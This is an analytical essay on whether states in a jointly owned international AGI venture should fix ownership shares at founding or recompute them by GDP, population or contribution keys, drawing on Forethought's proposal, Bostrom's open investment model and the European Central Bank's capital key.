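# Fixed or recalculated shares: dividing ownership of a joint international AI venture as AI changes national economies

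## What an ownership key decides and how it can change over time

Several AI governance researchers have proposed that states jointly own a body that develops or controls the most advanced AI systems. Such a venture would need an ownership key, a rule that sets the percentage each state owns based on facts such as its gross domestic product (GDP), population, payments or use of the service. Under a GDP key, each member's ownership share equals its share of the members' combined GDP. Under a contribution key, it equals the member's share of the money or other resources paid in. A state's founding share is the percentage it holds on the first day.

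Members of most joint bodies argue over the key most at the founding, because the relative sizes of large economies usually change slowly. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes economic growth on the scale of the industrial revolution, could make them change faster. If some members start to grow several times faster than others, a GDP key that seemed reasonable at the founding will give very different percentages ten years later. The members then need to decide whether to update ownership to match those percentages or keep the original shares.

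### Profits, votes and the duty to pay

A share in a company usually carries a claim on profits and a vote. In an international body, it often also carries an obligation to cover a matching part of the costs. An organisation can divide profits, votes and costs among its members in different proportions, and existing organisations often do.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, lists several voting arrangements in *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). The list is rough, as its author spent about 20 hours on it and took much of the information from conversations with language models. At the World Bank's main lending arm, votes follow each member's share of the capital, apart from roughly 5% that members hold as basic votes. ITER, the international fusion project, weights votes by contribution,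 which gives the European Union about 45% and every other member 10%. Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network, weighted votes by use. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, big economies pay far more than small ones, but each state has one vote. The World Bank's investment insurance arm goes furthest in separating votes from financial contributions, adding "parity votes" so that developed and developing countries have equal totals, whatever capital they hold.

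Members' votes can also stop matching what they pay if the ownership shares are neglected. When the World Bank began, ownership shares closely matched what members actually paid. According to an assessment that Forethought quotes, some large shareholders, especially the United States, now have influence out of proportion to their current costs.

The distinction between votes, profits and contributions matters more once shares can change. Votes always sum to 100%, so a state whose share falls from 7% to 4% loses almost half its voting power, and the venture's success can't make up for that. Profits can grow, so 4% of a large profit may be worth more than 7% of a small one. A government might therefore want its share of votes fixed but care less about whether its share of profits changes, or the reverse, while insisting that its contributions follow its current income.

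A claim on profits also doesn't guarantee access to the technology, so a state could collect dividends from a venture without being allowed to use its best models. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) treats sharing financial proceeds (through cash transfers, equity in AI companies or a global fund) as a separate option from sharing computing power or access to AI systems.

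### One proposed division

No jointly owned venture of this kind exists. There is, however, at least one proposal detailed enough to argue with: Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published in January. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than the people who do them now. The plan has nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the semiconductor supply chain. Forethought divides the equity as follows:

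- 52% goes to the United States.
- 15% goes to the other eight founders together.
- 10% goes to countries "in good standing", half of it in equal portions per country and half by population.
- 23% is for sale in stages to non-founding members, including companies and individuals.

Very little of this division comes from a formula. Forethought justifies the American 52% by political feasibility rather than an ordinary ownership key, since the United States already dominates AI and would probably dominate any alternative. It does not specify how the other eight founders would divide their 15%. An equal split would give each just under 1.9%, while a split by GDP would leave New Zealand, by far the smallest economy among them, well short of 1%. The choice matters because Forethought would restrict seats on the governing board to countries with more than 1% of the investment.

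The 10% reserve is the part actually divided by ownership keys, with half split equally among qualifying countries and half split by population. If 150 countries qualified, each would receive about 0.03% of the equity from the equal half, and a country with a tenth of the qualifying population would receive another 0.5% from the other half. These percentages could still change, because populations change and countries can gain or lose good standing. To keep good standing, a country must not attack the venture's members or train very large models without the venture's permission.

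The proposal links profits, votes and payment for founders, who invest in proportion to their equity, but separates them for other participants. Non-member countries in good standing receive part of the profits without having to invest. Companies invest and receive profits but have no vote.

That last rule makes it unclear how much voting power the American 52% carries. Forethought gives the United States 52% of votes as well as 52% of equity, which is consistent only if votes are counted as a share of all equity. If only voting equity counts, the reserve carries no votes, and companies buy all of the 23%, the United States would hold 52 of 67 votes, or about 78%. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone under either count. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds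 of the founders, or six of the nine. The draft treaty in Forethought's appendix omits the founders' condition, presumably by mistake. Without that condition, 78% of the votes would let the United States make every decision alone.

Selling equity in stages can pay for successively larger training runs. Because Forethought sets the 23% aside from the start, these sales don't change the founders' percentages. If the venture later needed more money than these sales raised and issued new shares, everyone's percentage would fall unless they bought in. A pre-emptive right lets each member buy enough of a new issue to keep its percentage, but it protects only members who can afford to use it.

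Forethought calls its own figures "almost certainly off-base in the specifics", and its draft treaty has the whole arrangement expire in any case. In *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which introduces the set of notes containing the proposal, Forethought describes most of the work as a line of research it doesn't currently plan to pursue. The figures are useful mainly because most proposals at this level don't say who would own what.

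On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched a joint research laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative, with the European Commission (Élysée, *Europe Launches EFAI*, 2026). It starts with more than €1 billion, including €800 million that private founding partners have committed over five years, and the participating states plan to add 100 million GPU hours of public computing a year. Because it is a non-profit, it will have no dividend to divide, but its members will still have to settle who pays and who decides.

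Other governments have asked for supervision without addressing ownership. In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in September that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body.

Some researchers have discussed joint ownership. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a US-led public-private partnership with allies, in which several states each take on part of the debt so that no single government makes an enormous bet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers the model he sets out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), which leaves development to corporations and opens them to investors everywhere. A state's stake would then depend on what it bought, so there would be no ownership key to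 recalculate.

### Four positions and a worked example

If states set up a venture and agree on a key, they could fix the founding shares for good, so that later changes in their economies do not affect ownership. They could instead recompute the shares every few years by applying the same key to new data. They could also make the founding shares provisional, with a date or an event after which members must negotiate new ones. Or they could recompute within limits, for instance with a ceiling and a floor on any one state's share, or with compression, a mathematical adjustment that shrinks large shares and enlarges small ones.

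These positions can be combined. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) recommends fixed, weighted votes within an explicitly interim arrangement, and concedes that fixed weights could become "very disproportionate" over time.

Recalculating shares causes drift, meaning that the shares change over time. Fixing them creates a representation gap, which is the difference between the share a state holds and the share the current formula would give it. A hypothetical venture with four members illustrates how large each can get. Each member votes and collects profits as a single holder. A is the leader in AI, B represents the other rich states, C middle-income countries and D low-income countries. For ten years, their economies grow at 15%, 8%, 5% and 4% a year, respectively, while their populations stay constant.

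These growth rates are assumptions, not forecasts. Dennis and colleagues note that economists disagree a good deal about how much AI will add to growth. In the table, the members' combined GDP at founding is 100, and the mixed key averages a member's GDP share and population share.

| Member | Population share | GDP share, year 0 | Growth per year | GDP, year 10 | GDP share, year 10 | Mixed key, year 0 | Mixed key, year 10 |
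|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 25% | 15% | 101.1 | 42.0% | 15.0% | 23.5% |
| B | 10% | 35% | 8% | 75.6 | 31.4% | 22.5% | 20.7% |
| C | 45% | 33% | 5% | 53.8 | 22.3% | 39.0% | 33.7% |
| D | 40% | 7% | 4% | 10.4 | 4.3% | 23.5% | 22.2% |

(Rounding keeps some columns from adding up exactly.)

A's economy starts at 25 and grows by 15% ten times, a factor of 4.05, to reach 101.1. B's grows by a factor of 2.16, C's by 1.63 and D's by 1.48. The total is then 240.8, and A's economy is 42.0% of it. Under a GDP key with recomputation, A's share has drifted up by 17 points. With fixed shares, A still holds 25%, and its representation gap is the same 17 points.

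The rule behind the table is short. Over any one year,

new share = old share × (1 + own growth) ÷ (1 + average growth),

where the average weights each member's growth by its current share of GDP. A share therefore rises only if the member grows faster than that weighted average. In the first year the average is 0.25 × 15 + 0.35 × 8 + 0.33 × 5 + 0.07 × 4, or about 8.5%. B, at 8%, falls just short. For a group of rich economies 8% would be an astonishing boom, and B loses ownership anyway.

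B's share also falls faster over time. As A becomes a larger part of the total, A's growth counts for more in the average growth rate, which rises to 9.9% by the tenth year. B loses about 0.15 of a percentage point in the first year and 0.56 in the last, although its own growth has not slowed.

The effect of this drift depends on whether the shares determine profits or votes. If the venture's profits grow in line with the members' combined GDP, D's 4.3% in year 10 pays out 48% more than its 7% did at founding. Growth doesn't offset a smaller share of the votes in this way, but the effect on decisions depends heavily on the majority rule. Under a simple majority, the drift changes nothing, because in both years any two of A, B and C can carry a decision and D's votes never tip the result. Under a two-thirds rule, B and C can overrule A at founding, with 68% between them. By year 10, A's three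 partners together have only 58%, so they can no longer overrule it. A gains this veto during the sixth year, when its share passes one third.

Adding population to the key makes ownership shares change more slowly. Under the mixed key, A goes from 15% to 23.5%, a rise of 8.5 points, which is half its rise under the GDP key. Relative to its starting share, though, A still gains 57%, against 68% under the GDP key. A starts well behind D and ends slightly ahead. The population half slows the change only because populations in the example stay constant, and Forethought argues that they might not after AGI, if states can create digital citizens.

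The effect of a contribution key depends on which payments it counts. If each year's ownership depends on that year's payments, and every member pays the same fraction of its GDP, the shares are the same as under the GDP key. If ownership depends on all of a member's payments to date, the early payments slow the change in shares. After ten annual payments, the first of them in the founding year, A is level with B at 33.5% instead of having 42.0%. A could change that result by paying a larger fraction of its GDP than the others, which a fast-growing member may well be able to afford.

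## The case for fixing shares at founding

If members fix their shares at founding, nobody can later change a state's percentage without its agreement. This favors states that were strong at the founding, but it can also protect weak states, especially those that give up something valuable to take part.

### Equity as payment for giving up frontier AI

A state might receive equity on condition that it stops its own development of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists the sharing of AI resources and technology among the incentives that could persuade states behind the frontier to join. Dennis and colleagues explain that a state loses less from losing the race if it expects part of the leader's gains. It may therefore do better to cut its own AI spending and take the payment, but only if it believes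 the promise.

The 10% reserve in Forethought's plan is a trade of this kind. A country that trains no model above 10²⁷ computing operations without permission gets equity, restricted access to the venture's models, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that members won't use AI to violate its sovereignty.

Forethought's reserve doesn't depend on GDP, but suppose the payment were based on each member's share of total GDP. A state with a tenth of the members' combined GDP gives up its AI industry and then grows at 5% a year while the others grow at 10%. After ten years, recalculating the shares would cut its stake from 10% to 6.5%. It would lose about a third of its equity because it gave up its AI industry as agreed, at a time when its economy was already 37% smaller than if it had kept pace. Fixing shares at founding removes this problem. Otherwise, a government that foresaw the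 loss would demand a larger share at the start or refuse to join.

The example assumes that giving up the development of frontier AI slows growth, which may be wrong. Most countries don't train frontier models and can still gain from using them. If a state that gives up development can buy the venture's best models at a fair price, its economy may keep pace, and recalculating shares would take little from it. Forethought, however, offers these countries only the models that the venture chooses to open to them.

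A fixed percentage can lose value in other ways. In Forethought's draft treaty, a two-thirds majority of votes decides whether a country is in good standing and can amend the treaty, so the states that owe the payment can cancel it. Taxes can also reduce what a share pays, and Bostrom points out that a company's taxes go mainly to the country where it is incorporated. If the host state took 30% of the profits in tax, a 10% share would pay out only 7% of what the venture earned.

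Dennis and colleagues warn that frontier states could break their promises and leave the recipients more dependent. The record on foreign aid isn't encouraging, since only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. Forethought's proposal would give the founding members some physical protection, including switches that can shut down the data centres and, if technically feasible, encrypted parts of the models that work only when two-thirds of the founders agree. Countries that receive equity for staying out of frontier development would not get these protections.

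### Secure title and Bostrom's open investment model

Investors also want to know that they will still own the same share of a venture when the profits arrive. Bostrom's open global investment model, in which corporations develop AGI and sell shares worldwide, starts from this concern. In the main example, a single American company, AGI Corp, sells shares even to rivals of the United States, with a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country. The American government regulates the company but promises not to nationalise it, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell.

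Bostrom hopes that rivals with a stake in the company will feel less need to race against it, and that powerful shareholders will defend its property rights because their own money is at risk. But he wrote in 2025 that this degree of participation was "certainly not enough" to make rivals abandon their own projects, though it might make those projects less urgent.

Bostrom uses the example of atomic energy to explain why states might rely on property law rather than a treaty. In 1943 and 1944 the United States promised Britain full cooperation after the war, but in 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from technology it had helped to develop. Under American law, a later statute overrides an earlier treaty. The Constitution, by contrast, requires the government to compensate owners, including foreign shareholders, when it takes their property. This protection has limits,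 since the United States has frozen or seized foreign assets during security crises.

States that want fixed shares in a joint venture should care about its legal form, because a 5% share may be safer as stock in a company than as a term in a treaty. Even so, if a state loses its stock and a court awards compensation, the state gets only money. If it joined to have a say in how AGI is used, it would still have lost that say.

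Percentages can change even when title is secure. In Bostrom's model, owners can trade their shares, so a state whose economy booms can buy more, up to the limit. The seller agrees to the change and gets paid, unlike a member whose share is cut by recomputation. A joint venture could copy this by fixing shares and letting members trade them, although a government short of cash might then sell a stake that its successors would badly want back.

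Bostrom also separates votes from profits, with illustrative classes of stock that carry one, ten or a thousand votes per share. If 1% of the shares belonged to the thousand-vote class and the rest to the one-vote class, the owners of that 1% would cast 91% of the votes, and the other shareholders would have almost no influence even though their right to profits would be secure.

Bostrom defends the model's fairness by comparing it with a project that the United States owns alone. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 when one person owns everything. He puts world stock ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92, and the American project at 0.96 even if every American counts as an equal owner. But ownership of a venture with many member states could be more equal than either. By the same method, the four-member venture in the worked example scores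 0.56 at founding, and 0.68 after ten years of recomputation under a GDP key. This method understates inequality under state ownership, because citizens rarely share equally in what their governments own, but the gap is large.

Fixed shares also give governments no reason to manipulate statistics after the founding. If shares were recalculated, members could reopen the choice of GDP measure at every review. On figures that Bostrom cites, the United States has 26% of world GDP at market exchange rates but only about 15% after adjusting for purchasing power. Members could also attract activity that exists largely on paper. Ireland's measured GDP jumped by about a quarter in 2015, mostly because multinational companies moved assets such as intellectual property there, and AI companies could do the same with the rights to their models.

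Before the founding, though, fixing shares strengthens a government's incentive to improve its figures, because its permanent share will depend on one year's numbers. If the venture pays states to give up frontier AI, a state also benefits from having an impressive programme to give up. The prospect of fixed shares could therefore speed up the race that the payment is meant to slow.

### Fixed shares as insurance

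Even a state that gives nothing up might want fixed shares, as insurance against doing badly out of AI. Suppose two states are equal today and know that AI will make one of them rich and leave the other poor, but not which. One will earn 90 and the other 10, and a venture they own together will pay out 20. With equal fixed shares, each receives 10, so they end up with 100 and 20. If shares follow later income, the richer state receives 18 and the poorer 2, so they end up with 108 and 12.

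Each state can expect 60 on average in both cases, but most governments would still care which one they got, because extra income matters more to a poor country than to a rich one. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, which makes a doubling of income equally valuable at every level. They can then calculate the gamble's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed income a state would accept in exchange for it. For a fifty-fifty gamble with logarithmic utility, this is the square root of the product of the two outcomes.

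| How the members divide the 20 | Winner's income | Loser's income | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No venture | 90 | 10 | 30.0 |
| Shares follow later income | 108 | 12 | 36.0 |
| Equal fixed shares | 100 | 20 | 44.7 |
| 10% to the winner, 90% to the loser | 92 | 28 | 50.8 |
| Everything to the loser | 90 | 30 | 52.0 |

Shares that follow income provide no insurance. They raise both incomes by a fifth, which leaves the winner nine times as rich as the loser, as it would be without the venture. Equal fixed shares cut the ratio to five, but giving the loser 90% cuts it to 3.3, and both states would prefer that before they knew which would win. The insurance argument therefore supports protecting losers more than it supports fixing shares. Members who accepted it would recalculate shares to give more to those whose economies had fallen behind, the opposite of what a GDP-based formula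 does.

In practice, a key that favours losers rewards governments for understating their growth. It also leaves the winner with 16 less than if shares followed income, compared with 8 less under equal fixed shares. The winner would have to accept this after it had won, when it was strongest and most able to leave, so fixed shares might provide the most insurance that a venture can enforce.

The value of fixing shares depends on how large the venture is. Fixed shares would be worth about 24% more than shares that follow income if the payout were 20, but only about 3% more if it were 2. At the other extreme, the venture might become so rich that a tiny stake covers every ordinary need. Bostrom considers this possibility and notes that many people and governments also care about their position relative to others, which no amount of growth can satisfy. A small guaranteed minimum would then meet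 ordinary needs without fixing anyone else's share.

Economists and philosophers have used similar reasoning to define fairness. The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that an impartial person should judge a society as if they had an equal chance of occupying any position in it, and prefer the one with the highest average utility. This is the calculation in the table for the two states. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society or the odds of ending up in any given place. Rawls thought they would try to make the worst-off as well off as possible. For the two states, that means comparing only the loser's income, which ranks the options in the same order.

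However, both theories are about people, while the table is about states. If the loser had ten times the winner's population, equal shares would give each of its citizens a tenth as much. Rawls also declined to extend the principle about the worst-off to relations between peoples, so a defender of fixed shares can use his method but can't claim his support.

The founders of an AI venture would already have some idea of who is likely to win. Dennis and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that the frontier AI states were mainly the United States and China, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to catch up. With the numbers above, a state that puts its chance of winning below 80% should still prefer the key that favours the loser. Between 80% and 87%, equal fixed shares suit it best, and above 87% it does better with shares that follow income. The argument therefore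 holds even if founders know a fair amount about their chances, but perhaps not if they are as confident as the United States would be.

A confident favourite would probably refuse equal shares. Suppose it obtains a fixed 90% at the founding. If it wins, it ends up with 108, the same as if shares followed income. If it loses, it has 28 instead of 12. The other state gets the same 12 if it loses, but 92 instead of 108 if it wins. This fixed split insures the stronger state at the weaker one's expense. The 52% that Forethought gives the United States could work this way, because the United States would keep its majority even if it lost its lead in AI.

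The argument so far concerns only profits. Extra income matters more to a poor state than to a rich one, but an extra vote may not, so members would need a separate reason to fix voting shares at founding.

### Just acquisition and legitimate expectations

Defenders of fixed shares can also argue from the nature of ownership. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick held that whether a distribution is just depends on how it came about. Pomona College's course notes, *Nozick on Justice*, explain that the theory has principles for acquiring goods, transferring them and correcting violations. Essential Scholars (2023) illustrates the idea with two children after Halloween, one with three chocolate bars and the other with 27 pieces of candy. An observer can't tell whether this is unfair without knowing how each child got their share.

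Nozick contrasted historical principles with patterned ones, which match what people hold to some characteristic such as need or merit. A recomputed GDP key is patterned, since ownership must keep matching economic size. Nozick objected that free exchange constantly upsets patterns. If a million basketball fans each pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain, he ends up rich, and restoring the old pattern means either forbidding the payments or taking the money. Similarly, if one member state sold half its share in the venture to another to pay for hospitals, the next recomputation would return that half to the seller, and the buyer would lose what it had paid for.

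The philosopher Hillel Steiner pointed out that these arguments apply only to patterns that someone keeps enforcing, not to a pattern used once to make the first assignment (Mack 2022, *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*). Fixed shares fit this exception almost exactly, since members could divide the venture by GDP on the first day and leave later changes to voluntary sales.

But if the founding treaty says that shares will follow GDP, each member acquired a share that moves with GDP, and recalculating it takes nothing that belongs to anyone. Legitimate expectations also depend on what the treaty promised. People who plan their lives around a public rule have some claim to what it promised. A state that closed its AI laboratories in return for a permanent 5% share has a very strong claim to that 5%, while a state that accepted 5% subject to review every five years has a claim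 to the review. Both arguments are good reasons to keep an agreement once it is made, but they don't settle whether the agreement should fix shares in the first place.

Nozick's theory also requires the original acquisition to be just, and critics of Bostrom's model doubt that it would be. In a 2025 online discussion of the paper, one critic objected that open investment would legitimize the huge gains of founders and early investors who had, in the critic's view, made an existential catastrophe more likely. The critic had turned down an invitation to invest in the AI company Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion. At the time of the discussion, Anthropic was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion.

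Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against confiscating, after the fact, what people earned under the existing rules. He added that governments could still tax enormous gains at higher rates, as long as those rates stayed well below 100%. His first point is a reasonable argument from legitimate expectations. The tax suggestion works less well for a venture owned by states, because no government above them can tax their dividends. The founders would have to write any such correction into the treaty.

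US Senator Bernie Sanders also challenges existing ownership. He wants the government to take half of the large AI companies because, according to CTV News, he believes they built the technology on human knowledge without permission or compensation. In Nozick's terms, this is a demand to put right an unjust acquisition. According to Mack, Nozick said he would like an account of the "half-lives" of historical injustices, meaning how quickly old wrongs lose their force. Fixed shares make this question more pressing, because they preserve any unfairness in the founding for as long as the venture lasts.

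### Whom the founding bargain binds

Founding shares reflect what each state could demand when the venture began. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an executive council that starts with the United States and China, on the grounds that decision-making power should reflect "underlying geopolitical realities". The agreement is meant to halt development rather than share a venture, and its council can admit other states. If a joint venture used the same reasoning to fix its shares permanently, they would continue to reflect the geopolitical conditions at its founding even after those conditions had changed.

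Forethought accepts that its nine founders are unrepresentative and that the arrangement is unjust to most of the world's population, but argues that nothing better may be feasible. That is a serious defence at the founding, but it weakens with time, since powerful states may not accept in year twenty a division they would have accepted in year one. States outside the venture also have bargaining power. In 2026, after reports that OpenAI might give the American government a 5% stake, an analyst told CTV News to expect other countries to demand similar arrangements as a condition of access to their markets. If the founders had already fixed all 100% of the shares, they could meet such demands only by giving up some of their own.

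A country formed after the founding would have the same difficulty, unless the founders had kept some shares in reserve. Growing populations would lose out more gradually. Two countries might start with equal shares and equal populations, with one population growing by 2.5% a year and the other shrinking by 0.5%. After 28 years, each citizen of the shrinking country would have a stake 2.3 times as large as that of each citizen of the growing one.

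Governments often bind their successors by treaty, and later governments can usually withdraw if the terms become intolerable. Withdrawal is worth much less to a state that dismantled its AI industry to join, because it can't easily rebuild that industry. It also can't count on renegotiating, especially if the venture copies the IMF's rule that a member's quota can't change without that member's consent.

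Fixed shares can hurt the slow-growing states they are meant to protect if the members also fix how much of the costs each must pay. In the four-member example, the low-income group D would still owe 7% of the costs in year ten, with only 4.3% of total GDP. Relative to its economy, it would pay 2.7 times as much as A, the leader in AI. Fixing only the claim on profits would avoid this.

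## The case for recomputing shares by formula

Fixed cost shares burden members whose economies grow slowly. Recomputing shares with a GDP key would remove that burden, because each member would pay the same fraction of its GDP. This is probably the easiest part of the case to accept, since a government has to pay out of its present income, however large its economy was when an earlier government signed the treaty.

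### Why shares should match present weight

Recomputing votes gives strong members more reason to stay in the venture when they could build one alone. By year ten A's economy, at 101.1, is slightly larger than all four economies combined at founding. If the founders could afford the venture then, A could now pay for one of the same size by itself. It would have all the votes in its own project, but with fixed shares it has only 25% in the joint venture. Recomputation raises that to 42%, which may still not be enough to keep A in. But 4.3% of a venture that includes A may be worth more to D than a larger share of one that A has left.

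A GDP key also gives poor states larger shares if they grow faster than other members. If D grew at 15% a year and A at 4%, D's share would rise from 7% to 14.5% in ten years, and A's would fall to 19%. With fixed shares, D would gain no votes as its economy grew.

Officials at existing institutions have made similar arguments. In 2010 Robert Zoellick, then the World Bank's president, argued that if the world's "economic and political tectonic plates are shifting", the Bank had to shift too (Vestergaarde and Wade, 2025). The IMF had already adopted a similar aim for its members' quotas. The Development Committee's *Report to Governors at the Spring Meetings on the 2025 Shareholding Review* (2026) adds the practical reason that small, regular adjustments keep the mismatch between shares and economic weight from growing until it is very hard to correct.

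A formula can also replace a political fight with a calculation, but only if it is binding. The World Bank's formula, which gives 80% of the weight to GDP and 20% to contributions to its fund for poor countries, is advisory. In the latest review, 45 of 189 countries held less than the formula would give them, but supporters of issuing new shares couldn't get the 75% of votes they needed. Under a binding formula, the change would have gone ahead unless opponents had the votes to stop it.

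### The European Central Bank's capital key

The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the euro area, has had a binding formula for its ownership shares since 1998. The national central banks of all EU countries own the ECB, and the formula, called the capital key, gives equal weight to population and GDP, like the mixed key in the worked example.

The European Union's *Statute of the European System of Central Banks* (2016) requires a new calculation of shares every five years. The European Commission supplies the data under rules in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 15 July 2003* (2003). The rules require one year of population figures and five years of GDP, converted into euros at average market exchange rates. The national central banks then transfer capital among themselves so that their holdings match the new percentages, and the total stays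 at about €10.8 billion.

The ECB also recalculates the key when a country joins or leaves the EU. The ECB's *Capital subscription* lists nine changes since the start of 1999, five regular updates and four due to changes in membership. Central banks can't sell their shares or pledge them as security, so recalculating the key never undoes a voluntary sale, as it would for the state that sold half its stake to pay for hospitals.

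In January 2024, 17 central banks' shares of the ECB's capital rose, nine fell and Latvia's stayed the same (ECB, 2023). Italy's share fell the most, by 0.72 percentage points to 13.10%. The largest gains were Ireland's, up 0.40 points to 1.78%, and Germany's, up 0.34 points to 21.77%. Only about 1.2% of the capital changed hands.

Ireland's gain was small in absolute terms but raised its share by 29%, and some of the GDP growth behind it was mainly an accounting effect. Multinationals moved large assets to Ireland in 2015. The 2024 key used GDP from 2016 to 2020, all after the move, while the previous key included only one year from that period. CaixaBank Research's *Ireland, the country that skews Europe’s statistics* (2026) explains that when a company moves a patent to Ireland, the statistics count both an investment and an import, which roughly cancel out. In later years, income from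 licensing the patent counts as exports and raises GDP.

Ireland's statisticians publish an alternative measure, modified final domestic demand, which excludes intellectual property purchases and aircraft bought for leasing. In the first quarter of 2026 Irish GDP fell by 7.6% while this measure rose by 0.3%. An AI venture could use a similar measure in its key, although the members would have to agree on what to exclude.

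Brexit caused a much larger change than any regular update. The Bank of England held 14.3% of the ECB's capital, which the ECB reallocated by recalculating the key for the remaining 27 countries (ECB, 2020). Germany's share rose from 18.4% to 21.4%. The ECB repaid the Bank of England only €58 million, because central banks outside the euro area pay in just 3.75% of their subscriptions. Euro area central banks had to pay for their larger shares in full, which added about €1.2 billion to the ECB's paid-up capital by 2022.

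### How little the key has drifted since 1998

These changes in membership make the official percentages a poor guide to drift. Fourteen countries have been members throughout, and dividing each one's share by the fourteen's combined share closely approximates the key they would have had on their own. The table shows the results for seven of them, using the key that the ECB (1998) published in December 1998 and the one in force since January 2024.

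| Country | Official share, 1998 | Official share, 2024 | Share among the 14, 1998 | Share among the 14, 2024 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 24.5% | 21.8% | 28.7% | 26.2% | −2.5 |
| France | 16.8% | 16.4% | 19.7% | 19.7% | −0.1 |
| Italy | 14.9% | 13.1% | 17.5% | 15.7% | −1.7 |
| Spain | 8.9% | 9.7% | 10.4% | 11.6% | +1.2 |
| Netherlands | 4.3% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | +0.8 |
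| Greece | 2.1% | 1.8% | 2.4% | 2.2% | −0.2 |
| Ireland | 0.8% | 1.8% | 1.0% | 2.1% | +1.1 |

(Changes come from unrounded figures.)

The first key used GDP from 1991 to 1995, under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 5 June 1998* (1998), so the GDP data behind the two keys are 25 years apart. Over that time, about 4.5% of the capital moved among the 14 countries. In the worked example, the same kind of key moves 8.5% of the capital in ten years, almost five times as fast.

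Not all of the movement reflects growth. In the first regular update, in 2004, Britain gained 1.3 percentage points and Germany lost 1.1, according to the ECB. The key converts GDP at market exchange rates, so the pound's strong rise in the late 1990s probably explains much of Britain's gain.

The ECB's key has been stable partly because most large members grew at similar rates. Ireland grew much faster and more than doubled its share, but it started with 1%, so this had little effect on other members. In an AI venture, the fastest-growing member could easily be the largest.

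The key also adjusts late because it uses old data. In January 2014 Greece's share rose from 1.95% to 2.03%, as the ECB reported, although its economy had shrunk by about a quarter since 2008. That update used GDP from 2006 to 2010, before most of the decline. Greece lost 15% of its share only in January 2019, when its economy was already growing again (ECB 2018).

With the ECB's timetable, the shares that took effect in year ten of the worked example would depend on GDP from years two to six. A's share of GDP over those years is 31.6%, compared with 42.0% in year ten. Its share under the mixed key would be 18.3% instead of 23.5%. This delay protects the other members from a brief boom in one member's economy, but it weakens the argument for recomputation because the new shares don't reflect members' current weight. With transformative AI, the members would have to choose between fresher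 data, which companies and governments can distort more easily, and shares that are always years out of date.

### Votes that do not follow the key

Very little power depends on the ECB's capital key. On the Governing Council, which sets interest rates, each member entitled to vote has one vote, regardless of capital. *A new member at the table* (Baez Seara and Deyanova, 2026) explains that the six members of the Executive Board always have a vote, while the national governors take turns. The governors of the five largest countries share four votes, and the other 16 governors share 11.

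Germany's governor therefore votes 80% of the time and Malta's 69%, even though Germany's central bank holds about 207 times as much capital. Each governor's group depends on a ranking based on GDP and the size of the country's financial sector. A large economic shift could move a governor between groups, but neither the 2019 nor the 2024 update did so, and the difference in how often the two groups vote is small anyway.

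The Governing Council weights votes by capital only for certain financial decisions, such as how to raise capital or distribute profits. But the key also determines how profits are divided and how much each central bank contributes to the ECB's foreign reserves, and it guides some of the ECB's bond purchases. When the ECB announced the 2019 update, Bloomberg's *ECB Will Tweak Capital Key, Cutting Italy's Share in Bond-Buying* pointed out that the change would affect how much stimulus reached the weakest economies.

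The ECB's experience is therefore good evidence that states will accept regular changes to their financial shares, but little evidence that they would accept an automatic loss of votes. An AI venture could copy the ECB and keep votes separate from ownership, but then recomputation would no longer help keep strong members by giving them more influence. If A cared mainly about deciding when to release a model, it probably wouldn't stay just for a larger share of the profits.

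### Recomputing a contribution key

A venture could instead recompute shares from what members pay in, or from how much they use the service, as Intelsat did every year. The International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a United Nations agency that finances farming in poor countries, allocates some of its votes based on what members pay in. Until February 1997, according to IFAD, three categories of countries each held a third of the votes regardless of contributions. The fund now creates new votes with each round of fundraising.

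Some of these votes are membership votes, which all members get equally. The rest are contribution votes, which follow each member's share of the money paid in that round. IFAD's *Voting Rights* explains that the fund recalculates contribution votes whenever payments change. By August 2024 the thirteenth round had created about 864 votes, 57% of them contribution votes. Members keep the votes they paid for in earlier rounds, so a large new payment changes the total gradually.

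The International Development Association, the World Bank's fund for poor countries, also ties votes to contributions, which its donors renegotiate every three years (Bretton Woods Project, *The World Bank shareholding review*, 2025).

A GDP key can move only as fast as economies grow apart, but a contribution key can move as soon as one government writes a larger cheque. Suppose shares depend on the current year's payments, and three members of the worked example each pay 1% of GDP while A pays 2%. A member with a fraction *s* of combined GDP that pays *k* times the others' rate gets

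share = *ks* ÷ (*ks* + 1 − *s*).

For A at founding, *s* is 0.25 and *k* is 2, so its share is 0.5 ÷ 1.25, or 40%. Under the GDP key, A would need nine years of 15% growth to reach 40%. If A kept paying at twice the others' rate, it would gain a majority during the sixth year and hold 59% by year ten.

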